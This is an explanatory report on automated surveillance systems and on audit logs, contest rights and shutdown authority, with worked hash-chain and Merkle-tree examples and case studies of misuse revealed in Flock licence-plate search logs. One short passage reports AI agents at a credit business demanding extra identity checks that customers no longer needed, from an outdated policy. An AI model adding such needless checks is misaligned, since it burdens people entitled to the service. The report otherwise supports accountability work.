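# Audit Logs, Rights to Contest and Shutdown Authority in Automated Monitoring Systems

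## What are automated monitoring systems, and which controls are at issue?

An automated monitoring system collects data about people and uses software to flag some of them for action. Police forces use such systems to scan faces and license plates in the street. Shops use them to spot people they have banned, welfare agencies to search claimants' records for signs of fraud, and online platforms to find accounts that break their rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* describes surveillance as close, sustained attention to someone in particular, for a particular reason. Automated systems instead start by examining everyone briefly, to find the few people who will then get an official's attention.

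Most of the people being monitored have done nothing wrong, and neither have some of the people the software flags. Three controls apply once a system is running. An audit log records how people use the system, a contest procedure lets a flagged person challenge a finding, and a shutdown authority can order the system to stop. Whether these controls make the monitoring more acceptable is a separate, moral question. What they can do depends on how alerts arise.

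### One alert, from camera to record

Live facial recognition software compares faces in a video feed with a list of wanted people. It is a convenient example because British agencies publish their procedures for using it. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) describes how this part of the Home Office, which pursues immigration offenders, uses the technology at ports.

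Before the deployment, staff compile a watchlist, in this case of people who are under a deportation order or wanted for an immigration-related crime. The software converts each person's photograph into a string of numbers called a biometric template. An authorising officer then signs a document explaining why the deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate. On the day, a camera films passers-by. The software finds each face, computes a template for it, compares that template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen, the software issues an alert.

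An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. An officer who does so talks to the person, may check their identity, and then either makes an arrest or apologises. Officers and commanders keep logs, and a deployment record lists the place, times, statistics and outcomes. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who triggers no alert. Personal data from alerts must be deleted within 24 hours, but the same policy provides for keeping the matched pairs of images so that reviewers can check the system's accuracy. It is unclear how these two rules fit together.

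The operator is the body that uses the system on people, here Immigration Enforcement. The vendor is the company that builds or maintains the software. At the ports, a police force also lends the operator the equipment and some of the staff. External oversight bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, play no part in individual alerts. The flagged person becomes involved last, and only if an officer approaches them. If an officer dismisses the alert at the screen, the person never learns of it.

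A license plate camera compares plates instead of faces. A fraud model in a welfare office may have no watchlist. Instead, it estimates from a claimant's records how likely fraud is and flags the claimant if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

### Why false alerts are normal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows why deciding by a threshold makes some mistakes unavoidable. Let y be the fact that matters about a person, such as whether a student cheated (1) or not (0). The ideal decision equals y, but nobody can observe y directly. The decision-maker instead looks at measurable features x and decides against the student whenever the probability p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Even with the true probabilities, this rule will condemn some innocent students, and whoever sets τ has accepted this. In practice there are more errors,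 because the software only estimates p and the data in x may be wrong.

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how rare people on the watchlist are. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 90 percent of those 20. It then produces 18 true alerts, and the false alerts come from the other 99,980 people.

| False alerts per innocent passer-by | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
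|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |

Both versions classify at least about 99.9 percent of the crowd correctly, but an officer who acts on an alert from the weaker one will usually stop the wrong person. In general, the share of alerts that are right is wd / (wd + nf), where w is the number of wanted people, d the detection rate, n the number of innocent people and f the false-alert rate. This share depends on the crowd as well as the software. If only two wanted people had passed instead of 20, just 15 percent of the better system's alerts would have been right.

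These rates are realistic. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one vendor's software on footage of 401 volunteers who had walked through real police deployments. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a threshold of 45, the laboratory expected the software to detect about 94 percent of wanted people and raise one false alert per 830 other people. At a threshold of 60, it expected 87 percent detection and one false alert per 20,000. The false-alert figures are rough because they are extrapolated from a test with a list of 180,000 faces, and the figure for the threshold of 60 rests on only two false alerts. In that test, at a threshold of 45, the false-alert rate was 5 percent for Black women and zero for white women.

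So the operator can change a setting to miss fewer people, but this produces more false alerts, and the reverse is also true. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, warns forces and vendors against focusing too much on the detection rate, since false alerts may become unmanageable. Immigration Enforcement has set its limit at one false alert per 1,000 people. In the hypothetical crowd above, 85 percent of a system's alerts could be wrong at that limit. Results in actual use can be much better. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after deployments in the year to September 2025 and recorded false alerts for 10 people. These figures don't give an accuracy rate, because arrests are not the same as true alerts, but they are far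 from the table's bottom row.

The system can also fail to flag a wanted person, as it did with two of the 20 in the example. Nobody will complain about a miss, and it produces no alert to log. Police can measure misses only by putting their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them past the camera.

### What each control does

An audit log records who used the system, when, on what data, for what stated reason and with what result. The European Union's AI Act will require that high-risk systems allow for "the automatic recording of events (logs)", though *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the provision did not yet apply in October 2026. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls for records of the whole process, from the commissioning of a system through the building of its model to its decisions and any later investigation. That seems right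 for facial recognition, because the threshold is set before the first alert, and a list of alerts can't show why it was set at 45 rather than 60.

Only a log lets an outsider reconstruct what happened across thousands of uses, but a log corrects nothing by itself and is only as reliable as the people who fill it in. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on organizations that keep records for accountability. Most respondents who noticed a change considered it an improvement, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events into favorable categories, or falsified entries.

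Contestability is the degree to which a flagged person can challenge a finding and have it reviewed and corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast it with recourse, which assumes the decision is correct and tells people what to change about themselves. A rejected borrower can pay off a debt, but someone flagged because his face resembles a wanted man's has nothing to change and needs the finding overturned. Drawing on earlier work by Lyons and colleagues, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists the parts of a working procedure: the system's decision, notice of it, notice that one may contest it, an explanation, a channel for objecting, and a review. The procedure can fail if any of these parts is missing.

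Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. The paper criticizes Alfrink and colleagues, whose broader definition also includes much of the debate over whether the system should be used at all. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing controls because it separates disputes about one finding from disputes about the practice.

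A London case shows the difference. In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson sued and the police agreed to pay a settlement, but the deployments continued. The force rewrote its facial recognition policy while the case was pending, but it had decided on a review two months before Thompson filed the claim, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the lawsuit. Thompson and another claimant had to bring a separate challenge to the new policy.

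Shutdown authority is the recognized power to order that a system stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, separates this power from the technical means of stopping, such as a switch. Authority concerns who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. At a British port, the commander on duty has full authority to suspend or end a deployment and must review it every two hours. That power covers only one deployment, so the cameras can return the following week under a new signed authorization. Only someone more senior, a court or a legislature can end the practice. A shutdown at that level prevents all future false alerts, including those nobody would have contested, but it also prevents true alerts and does nothing for people already wronged.

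### Error and misuse

Thompson's match was an error. The system flagged the wrong man while its users were pursuing their announced purpose. Misuse is a different kind of failure, in which someone with access uses the system for a purpose that the rules forbid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ex-spouse gathers damaging information for a custody fight. The software may work perfectly in such a case, and the better it works, the more it harms the target.

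Contesting suits errors, since people generally know that they are not the person on the list. It is nearly useless against misuse, because an officer who looks up a former partner's car doesn't notify the former partner. Logs are better at exposing misuse, since repeated searches for one plate with no case number attached will stand out to an auditor. A false alert won't stand out, because its entry looks just like that of a true alert until somebody checks the match and records the result. The College of Policing's *Terminology* allows for such results by distinguishing a false alert, which an officer dismisses on screen, from a confirmed false alert, which is discovered only after officers have approached the person. Not every force keeps such records. *Oversight*, a set of safeguards from the London-based campaign group Privacy International, says that American police forces leave questionable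 or negative facial recognition results out of their records, so that only the successes remain.

Error and misuse are not always easy to tell apart. The officers who stopped Thompson weren't misusing the cameras in this sense, but they did threaten arrest because of a software mistake. Some of the most contentious changes involve neither error nor misuse. An operator may openly decide to add a new category of people to the watchlist, after which the software works as intended, users follow the rules, and the log shows no violations. Individual challenges will do little to change such a decision. Privacy International proposes an independent body that would approve or reject new uses, audit the system, and hear grievances.

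### Where the controls fit in accountability

People often describe all of these controls as "accountability". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

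An audit log supports the explanation stage of accountability. It gives the forum material to ask about, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes of record-keeping in general. Publishing the log is not enough, because in Bovens's account transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinize what is published. A contest procedure leads to questioning and judgment, one case at a time. The choice of forum matters a good deal, because an operator that reviews its own alerts is a weaker forum than a court.

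A shutdown can be a consequence, since Bovens counts the power to block or amend an actor's decisions among the consequences a forum may impose. But a commander who packs up the cameras because of bad light is exercising control, which Bovens treats as the broader category, without holding anybody to account. The forum also does not have to stop the system itself. Ombudsmen in many countries can only investigate and recommend, yet they still get results when a parliament or minister supports them.

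Monitoring systems are hard to fit into this scheme because they involve so many actors. At the ports, a vendor wrote the software, a police force maintains it and tests it for bias, Immigration Enforcement chose the threshold and the watchlist, and an individual officer decides whom to stop. After a wrongful stop, each can blame another. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding the whole organization liable, or the official at the top, or every member alike, but Bovens thinks it morally better to judge individuals in proportion to what each contributed. That approach also requires the most evidence, because the forum has to know who did what.

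## What should a log record, and how can tampering be detected?

To find out who did what, a forum needs records that let someone who wasn't there reconstruct an alert. The table below shows an invented log entry for one facial recognition alert. For each field, the right-hand column lists what an investigator can't establish without it.

| Field | Sample entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
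| Case number | 1187 | Which other records belong to this alert |
| User | Officer 4471, logged in with a personal card | Who handled the alert |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 14:07:32 | Whether the deployment was still authorized |
| Query | Face 0932, compared with the whole watchlist | Whose face the software processed |
| Stated reason | Authorization 61, people wanted for robbery | Whether the use had an approved purpose |
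| Data source | Camera 2, north entrance | Whether poor light or a bad angle explains the match |
| Watchlist version | List of 14 November, 06:00 | Which photographs the software searched |
| Software version | 4.2 | Whether a fault that the vendor later fixed played a part |
| Threshold | 60 | How strict the system was at that moment |
| Score | 63, against watchlist photograph 5120 | How close the match was, and with whom |
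| Human decision | "Match", nine seconds after the alert | Whether anyone compared the images |
| Later action | Stopped, identity checked, released 14:21, wrong person | Whether the alert was false |

Suppose the man the officers stopped complains, and an investigator opens this entry. She can see that the match only just counted, because the entry records both the score of 63 and the threshold of 60. With the score alone she couldn't tell, since 63 would be comfortably above a threshold of 45.

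Suppose photograph 5120 was old and blurred, and somebody has since replaced it with a better one. If the log records the watchlist version, the investigator can retrieve that morning's list and see that whoever compiled it is partly to blame. Otherwise, she will compare the man with a photograph the software never used, and may conclude that the officer was careless.

The log for a license plate database needs much the same fields, but an officer often starts the search by typing in a plate. The stated reason then matters more, because there is no alert to show why the officer was interested in that car.

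*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit business that used AI agents to check applicants' identities. The business logged what the agents did but not the case number, so its internal auditors couldn't trace the logs to the decisions they concerned. The agents were also working from an outdated policy and demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Adversarial testing had caught neither problem. Recording the case number and policy version in every entry would have made both much easier to find.

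Software can't fill in the last two rows of the table by itself, and designers also seem to pay more attention to recording what software does than to what happens next. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. It found a clear account of monitoring records in 37, and a clear way for affected people to challenge an action in only one. It covers only what the documents disclose, so some systems may have better procedures than it suggests.

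### What European law requires

The EU has two sets of logging rules, and only the older one applied to police databases at the end of 2026. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors, requires member states to make them log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data in automated systems. When someone consults or discloses data, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. It must also identify the person who did so "as far as possible", along with anyone who received the data.

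In a 2017 opinion, WP29, which then brought together Europe's national data protection authorities, asked for logs to identify the person behind every operation, including an outside contractor fixing a fault. It suggested that systems could refuse access until the user gives a reason. It also pointed out that logs deter misuse only if somebody analyzes them, and become useless if nobody protects them from alteration.

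Britain wrote the same duties into its own law in 2018 but has since dropped one. According to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), police no longer need to log why their staff looked at or disclosed personal information. The change took effect two months after the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* became law in June 2025. The government argued that people who look up records improperly are unlikely to enter an honest reason, and that police systems are hard to adapt to record reasons. Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law*, which mainly covered police use of cloud services, objected that the government was removing requirements because police weren't complying with them.

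A dishonest officer will lie about the reason for a search, but an auditor can check the reason entered. If the officer enters case 318, the auditor can open that case and see whether it involves the car. If the system has no field for a reason, the auditor has to guess which searches to question and then rely on whatever explanation the officer gives months later. Technical difficulty is a better argument against requiring a reason, but it justifies allowing more time to comply rather than dropping the requirement.

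The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for the monitoring software itself. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and let both the vendor and the operator monitor how the system performs. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which data fields to record. The appliedAI Institute notes that these should follow from the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists 19 common attributes of a log entry, including the user, the time, the software version and its settings, the source of the input data, and the output.

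Article 12(3) is more specific about remote biometric identification, the category that includes live facial recognition. Logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which forbids an operator to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check where it would be disproportionate, so a police log might contain one name instead of two.

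These four items would preserve the time, watchlist, face and verifying officers in the sample entry, but not the threshold, the score, the software version, the stated reason or what happened to the man. Article 12's general purposes arguably require the threshold and score too, because nobody can monitor a matching system properly without them, but the text is unclear. The outcome of the stop is the most likely to be left out, because it happens in the street and the software can't record it.

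Vendors (under Article 19) and operators (under Article 26(6)) must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. AESIA's guide stresses that each has this duty only for logs under its own control. If a vendor hosts the whole system, a police force using it may control no logs and will depend on its contract for access to them.

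None of these AI Act duties applied yet in December 2026. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems for law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved that date to 2 December 2027. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

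The rules apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to keep these logs.

### From hash to published root

The people with the most to hide may also be the best placed to alter a log. An administrator at a police force or a vendor can go back and add a case number to the record of an embarrassing search. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, though it can't prevent it.

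The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover unknown data from its hash.

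Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so the following example uses a toy version:

H(a, b) = the last three digits of 7a + 3b + 5

Suppose a log records four license plate searches, and each entry is just the search's case number. The third officer had no case, so the third entry is 0. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and the previous hash, with 0 used as the previous hash for the first entry. In this example, the hash H(p, c) is the last three digits of 7p + 3c + 5, where p is the previous hash and c is the case number. The first hash is H(0, 301) = 908. The second is H(908, 305) = 276, because 7 × 908 + 3 × 305 + 5 = 7,276.

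| Entry | Original case number | Original hash | Altered case number | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 908 | 301 | 908 |
| 2 | 305 | 276 | 305 | 276 |
| 3 | 0 (none) | 937 | **318** | **891** |
| 4 | 309 | 491 | 309 | **169** |

After a complaint, an administrator adds a case number, 318, to the third search. If she leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at entry 3. If she replaces the last two hashes as well as the entry, the file will be consistent again. The only remaining evidence is that the final hash has changed from 491 to 169, and that change is detectable only if someone outside her control has kept a record of the 491.

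(The toy function would be useless in practice, because case 1301 has the same hash as case 301. A forger could swap one for the other without changing anything else. SHA-256 exists to rule out such swaps.)

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a chain for machines that only occasionally contact a trusted machine elsewhere. The two machines start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody without the key could produce. It then replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old key.

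An intruder who takes over after entry 500 will find the key for entry 501. Because hashes can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge the first 500 codes. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recalculate every code and check the log.

The intruder can still delete old entries or write false new ones. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a paper printout or a write-once disc. A more serious problem for monitoring systems is that the scheme depends on the logging machine being trustworthy until someone breaks into it. A police force that runs its own logger could secretly copy every key from the first day.

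Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, drop that assumption and treat whoever keeps the log as untrustworthy from the start. They also make the log much cheaper to check. With a plain chain, an auditor who wants to verify one entry has to process every entry between it and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach instead use a Merkle tree, an older structure in which the keeper hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash is left. This last hash is the root. For the original four searches, with H(0, x) as the hash of an entry, the tree looks like this:

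```
root                  360
                    /     \
pairs            121       836
                /   \     /   \
entry hashes  908   920 005   932
case numbers  301   305   0   309
```

Changing the third case number to 318 changes 005 to 959, 836 to 514 and the root from 360 to 394. If the operator has already published the original root, it can't pass off the altered log as the original.

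To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, 932 and 121. The auditor hashes the entry to get 005, combines that with 932 to get 836, and combines 121 with 836 to get 360. This matches the published root, which confirms that the entry is in the log without her seeing the other three entries.

Such a proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. On a real log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced proofs of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, fast enough to log a million searches in under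 ten minutes, so neither proof size nor processing time is a good reason to do without this protection.

An auditor also needs to check that today's log is a continuation of yesterday's. Suppose she recorded a root of 121 when the log held two entries. The operator now announces a root of 360 for four entries and supplies 836, the hash of the two new ones. She calculates H(121, 836) and gets 360, which shows that the first two entries are still there and unchanged. If the operator had altered or removed either of them, her result would not match the announced root.

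The method works on a large scale. In *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) noted that Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in this way. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

### Who should hold the root?

A root kept only on the operator's own computers proves very little, because whoever changes the log can change the root too. The operator has to publish the root or give it to someone outside its control, such as a regulator or a court.

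One outside holder of the root may not be enough. A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the regulator and another for a court, and each would pass every test against its own root. Crosby and Wallach want auditors to compare the roots they receive, or the operator to publish a single root where everyone can see it. They assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

If a police force publishes a root every midnight, an administrator can alter the record of a noon search for the next 12 hours without leaving a trace. In Crosby and Wallach's design, every new entry produces a new signed root, which the user's machine immediately passes to auditors. This removes the 12-hour window but requires an outside party that is always available to receive roots.

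Schneier and Kelsey suggest a cheaper arrangement in which several logging machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. Neighboring police forces could do this without any new institution. To alter its log undetected, a force would then need the help of every force that had recorded its hashes. That would be difficult, but forces that work together every day may be less skeptical of each other than outside auditors would be.

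### What an intact log cannot show

A valid proof shows that nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received the root hash covering it, but the entry may still be false, and the log may be incomplete.

The most serious gap is a search that was never logged. Crosby and Wallach accept that insiders with high-level access may act without logging anything. If an administrator bypasses the normal search page and reads the plate database directly, the log's Merkle tree remains valid. The best defense is to make the system withhold results until the logger has accepted an entry, which fits WP29's advice to build logging into the way people get access. An auditor can also compare the number of queries the database has answered with the number of entries in the log. Neither measure covers searches of an exported copy of the data.

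The tree also preserves false reasons. If the third officer had entered case 309, a real case unrelated to the car, the tree would have kept that entry like any other. The record is still useful, because the officer has to choose the false reason at the time of the search and can't substitute a better one after a complaint. But hashing can't show that the reason is false, so someone still has to compare the log with the case files.

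Shared passwords can also make a log misleading, because "Officer 4471" means whoever was using account 4471. If a whole shift works on a computer that one colleague logged in to that morning, even an unaltered log will point to the wrong person, perhaps convincingly. The ICO gives the example of an officer whom colleagues suspect of looking up a neighbor on the Police National Computer, where the log should assist an internal investigation. The log can identify the culprit only if nobody else could have used the account. Personal cards or fingerprint readers make this more likely, though they are less convenient.

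Tamper-evidence therefore works best against a cover-up. It is much less effective against someone who planned the deception before the search, and useless if nobody examines the log.

### Logs that expose people

A detailed log is itself a record of surveillance, so some people will reasonably object to it. A list of plate searches reveals who the police were interested in and when. A facial recognition log that meets Article 12(3) contains pictures of everyone the software matched, including by mistake. The man in the sample entry did nothing wrong, but the log still shows that police stopped him while looking for robbers.

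Retention rules can make this worse. A six-month minimum would keep personal data from alerts about 180 times as long as the 24 hours Immigration Enforcement generally allows. Logs also record what staff do in the system throughout their working day. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which keeping records for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and led to resistance.

One reply is to restrict how the log may be used. Article 25 allows its use only for checking that processing is lawful, self-monitoring, data security and criminal proceedings. WP29 reads "criminal proceedings" narrowly, so prosecutors could use logs in a case about misuse of data but not to investigate a burglary. The ICO counts internal disciplinary hearings as self-monitoring. These limits are sensible, but they depend on the organization that holds the log to follow them, and it may be under great pressure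 to search the log after a serious crime.

Encryption can enforce part of the restriction. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, which depends on the type of entry. The trusted machine gives each reader keys only for the types they may see. Because the hash chain is computed from the encrypted entries, a reader can verify the whole log, including the parts they can't read. An auditor could thus confirm, without learning any plate numbers, that no search has been removed from the log.

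Shi and DiFranzo recommend something similar for AI agents, with different views of the same record for different readers. An affected person might see only the action that concerned them, the authority behind it, the organization responsible and how to have it corrected. This summary can leave out evidence the person needs for a challenge, so it should include an identifier that links to the full entry.

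The operator can also log less data. The ICO tells police not to copy erased data into the log of its erasure, because recording who erased which record and when is enough. Similarly, an entry could contain only a reference number for a face, with the image stored elsewhere and deleted sooner. The AI Act limits this approach for the systems it covers, because Article 12(3) requires the log to include the matched input.

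WP29 describes a trade-off in how long to keep the log. People often learn only much later that police have processed their data, and they need the log to find out what happened. But a log that outlasts the data also preserves part of what the police were supposed to delete. WP29 set no retention period, leaving the decision to be made case by case. The rules it cites for the Schengen Information System, Europe's shared database of wanted people and objects, require access logs to be deleted after one to three years. The AI Act's six-month minimum looks short by comparison.

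A tamper-evident log can allow deletion if it uses a Merkle tree. The operator erases an old entry but keeps its hash, so the root hash can still be recomputed. Crosby and Wallach also show how the operator can prove that it removed only entries that met an agreed rule, such as being more than three years old. The remaining hash could still reveal a deleted license plate, because plates are so short that someone could hash every possible one until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and destroying that number together with the entry.

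A sensible compromise might be to keep the user, time and reason for about three years, since misuse often comes to light slowly, and to delete the face images within weeks unless somebody disputes the match. Because the AI Act sets a six-month minimum, deleting the images that early would need support from data protection law. Anyone who discovered a false match late could still learn the score and the officer's number, but would have no picture to prove that the software had confused two people.

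## What have search logs revealed about license plate cameras?

Much of what Americans know about how police use license plate cameras comes from search logs. The best-known logs belong to customers of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that has been installing cameras since 2017 and now dominates the market. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), which reprints a Washington Post investigation, reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras, 20 billion plate scans a month and 140,000 active users.

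### How one search reaches thousands of networks

A Flock camera photographs every car that passes. Software reads the plate, notes features such as color and make, and stores them with the time and place in the company's database. Flock kept these records for 30 days by default until it shortened the period in August 2026. An officer can type in a plate to see where the car has been, or search by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. An officer can also add a plate to a watchlist, which Flock calls a hot list, and get an alert whenever a camera detects it. Flock doesn't require a warrant for a search.

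Police forces can also search each other's cameras. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that each force can keep its camera network private or share it with agencies it names, agencies within a certain distance, or all agencies in the state or country. A force can turn on national sharing by ticking one box. Shops and neighborhood associations can let police search their cameras too, though Flock says they can't search police cameras in return.

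Before searching, the officer fills in a reason field. For years this was free text, and Flock didn't offer forces a way to require a case number until July 2025. The search then appears in two kinds of log:

- The Organization Audit lists searches by an agency's own staff.
- The Network Audit lists outsiders' searches of that agency's cameras.

In 2025, both logs recorded the user's name, the agency, the time, the plate, the reason, any case number, and how many networks the search covered, but not what the search found.

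For example, on 23 May 2025 someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington state ran two searches and gave the reason as "ICE", presumably meaning Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. The office's Organization Audit shows that the searches covered 89 networks, but doesn't name them. The university's researchers found the searches in the Network Audits of at least 10 other agencies.

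A police chief who suspects one of her own officers of stalking can use the Organization Audit to check that officer's searches. The Network Audit shows a city which outsiders have searched its cameras. It is easy to misread because an officer's nationwide search for one car leaves an entry in thousands of Network Audits, even if the car has never been near most of the places they cover.

### Searches from outside

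Dayton, Ohio, had a policy against using its camera data for immigration enforcement. On 1 May 2026 its police chief announced that outside agencies had run 7,100 searches citing immigration-related purposes. According to WOSU (2026), an internal review found that a former commander had never set the restrictions the policy required. The chief called it "user error" and blamed the department rather than the system.

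The chief also told WHIO that the searches weren't specific to Dayton, and that the police couldn't confirm whether any had returned data. So the log doesn't show 7,100 attempts to find people in Dayton, but it does show that the city broke its promise, because the policy was about who could use the data, whether or not they found anyone.

The police stressed that they had found the problem themselves. They cut off federal agencies in January and everyone else by 7 April. But the commander who had left the restrictions off was the person best placed to notice earlier. WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026) reports that the city set aside $30,000 for an audit of the logs and in November hired a law firm to find out who knew what and when. Search logs can't show what supervisors knew, because they record only searches.

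Police in Columbus, also in Ohio, audited their log at a council member's request and found up to 15,577 searches with a possible immigration purpose, WYSO (2026) reported. WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) adds that the log held almost 20 million searches and that a Columbus officer had made only one of the suspect ones. The suspect searches were fewer than one in a thousand of the total. However, such an audit can count only searches for which the officer wrote down an immigration-related reason.

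*Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reported that a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, had used a public records request to find that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1.6 million times. The police could have looked up these figures in their own Network Audit at any time. The searches average about 3,500 per agency. It is unlikely that each agency had that many reasons to look for a car in one Texas city, so most of these were probably wide searches that happened to include Pflugerville.

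Dayton's police had failed to restrict access, but the police department in Oxnard, California, had limited access to California. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an audit in Oxnard found Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" without the department's knowledge. An internal audit in Mountain View, California, also reportedly found that a nationwide search setting had opened a single intersection camera to federal agencies between August and November 2024, though this evidence is weaker because it comes from an activist tracker, fuckflock.pages.dev.

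The university's study is the most systematic of these investigations. The researchers asked 48 agencies in Washington state for their logs and sharing settings, and had received records from 35 by October 2025. The logs showed that the US Border Patrol had searched the cameras of at least 17 agencies that year, mostly between May and August. At least ten police departments had not explicitly authorized these searches. Renton's sharing report, for instance, listed no federal agencies, yet its Network Audit for 23 June contained Border Patrol searches with the reason "usbp".

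Flock said it had run a pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency, and admitted that it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about it. The researchers couldn't establish whether the departments had turned on national sharing without understanding it or whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access. Search logs should therefore come with a log of settings that records who opened the network and when.

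Some agencies seem never to have looked at their logs. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request, saying it had never run either report and so had no records. In several other places, the staff handling the request didn't appear to know how to find the logs.

### What officers wrote in the reason field

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It checked the logs for words connected with protests and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. In many cases the only reason recorded was "protest".

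Officers mentioned a protest in hundreds of the 12 million searches, or fewer than one in 10,000. Some of these searches were plainly legitimate, such as the 22 that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran after a tip that someone meant to harm protesters. But the count includes only searches where officers mentioned a protest. For about 20 percent of all searches, some 2.4 million, officers gave a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query", so nobody can determine the purpose from the log.

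EFF did a second analysis of searches made between June 2024 and October 2025, and found that more than 80 agencies had used a slur for Romani people or similar language in hundreds of searches. Many of these searches mentioned no crime. They went through thousands of other agencies' networks, and none of those agencies appears to have objected.

Police gave EFF several explanations. A department in Palos Heights, Illinois, said its two dozen searches all concerned one suspected contracting fraud, but agreed that the language was unacceptable. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, defended more than 150 searches, saying their detectives had to use the terms already attached to other agencies' case files. These explanations may be true. The log shows that officers used the words and suggests that some were treating ethnicity as a lead, but only the case files could show whether they had evidence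 of a crime.

On 9 May 2025, a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched license plate cameras across the country for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The entry appeared in the Network Audit of Prosser, a city in Washington state, where abortion is legal.

All these discoveries depended on officers' candor. An officer who had typed "investigation" in any of these cases would have escaped notice.

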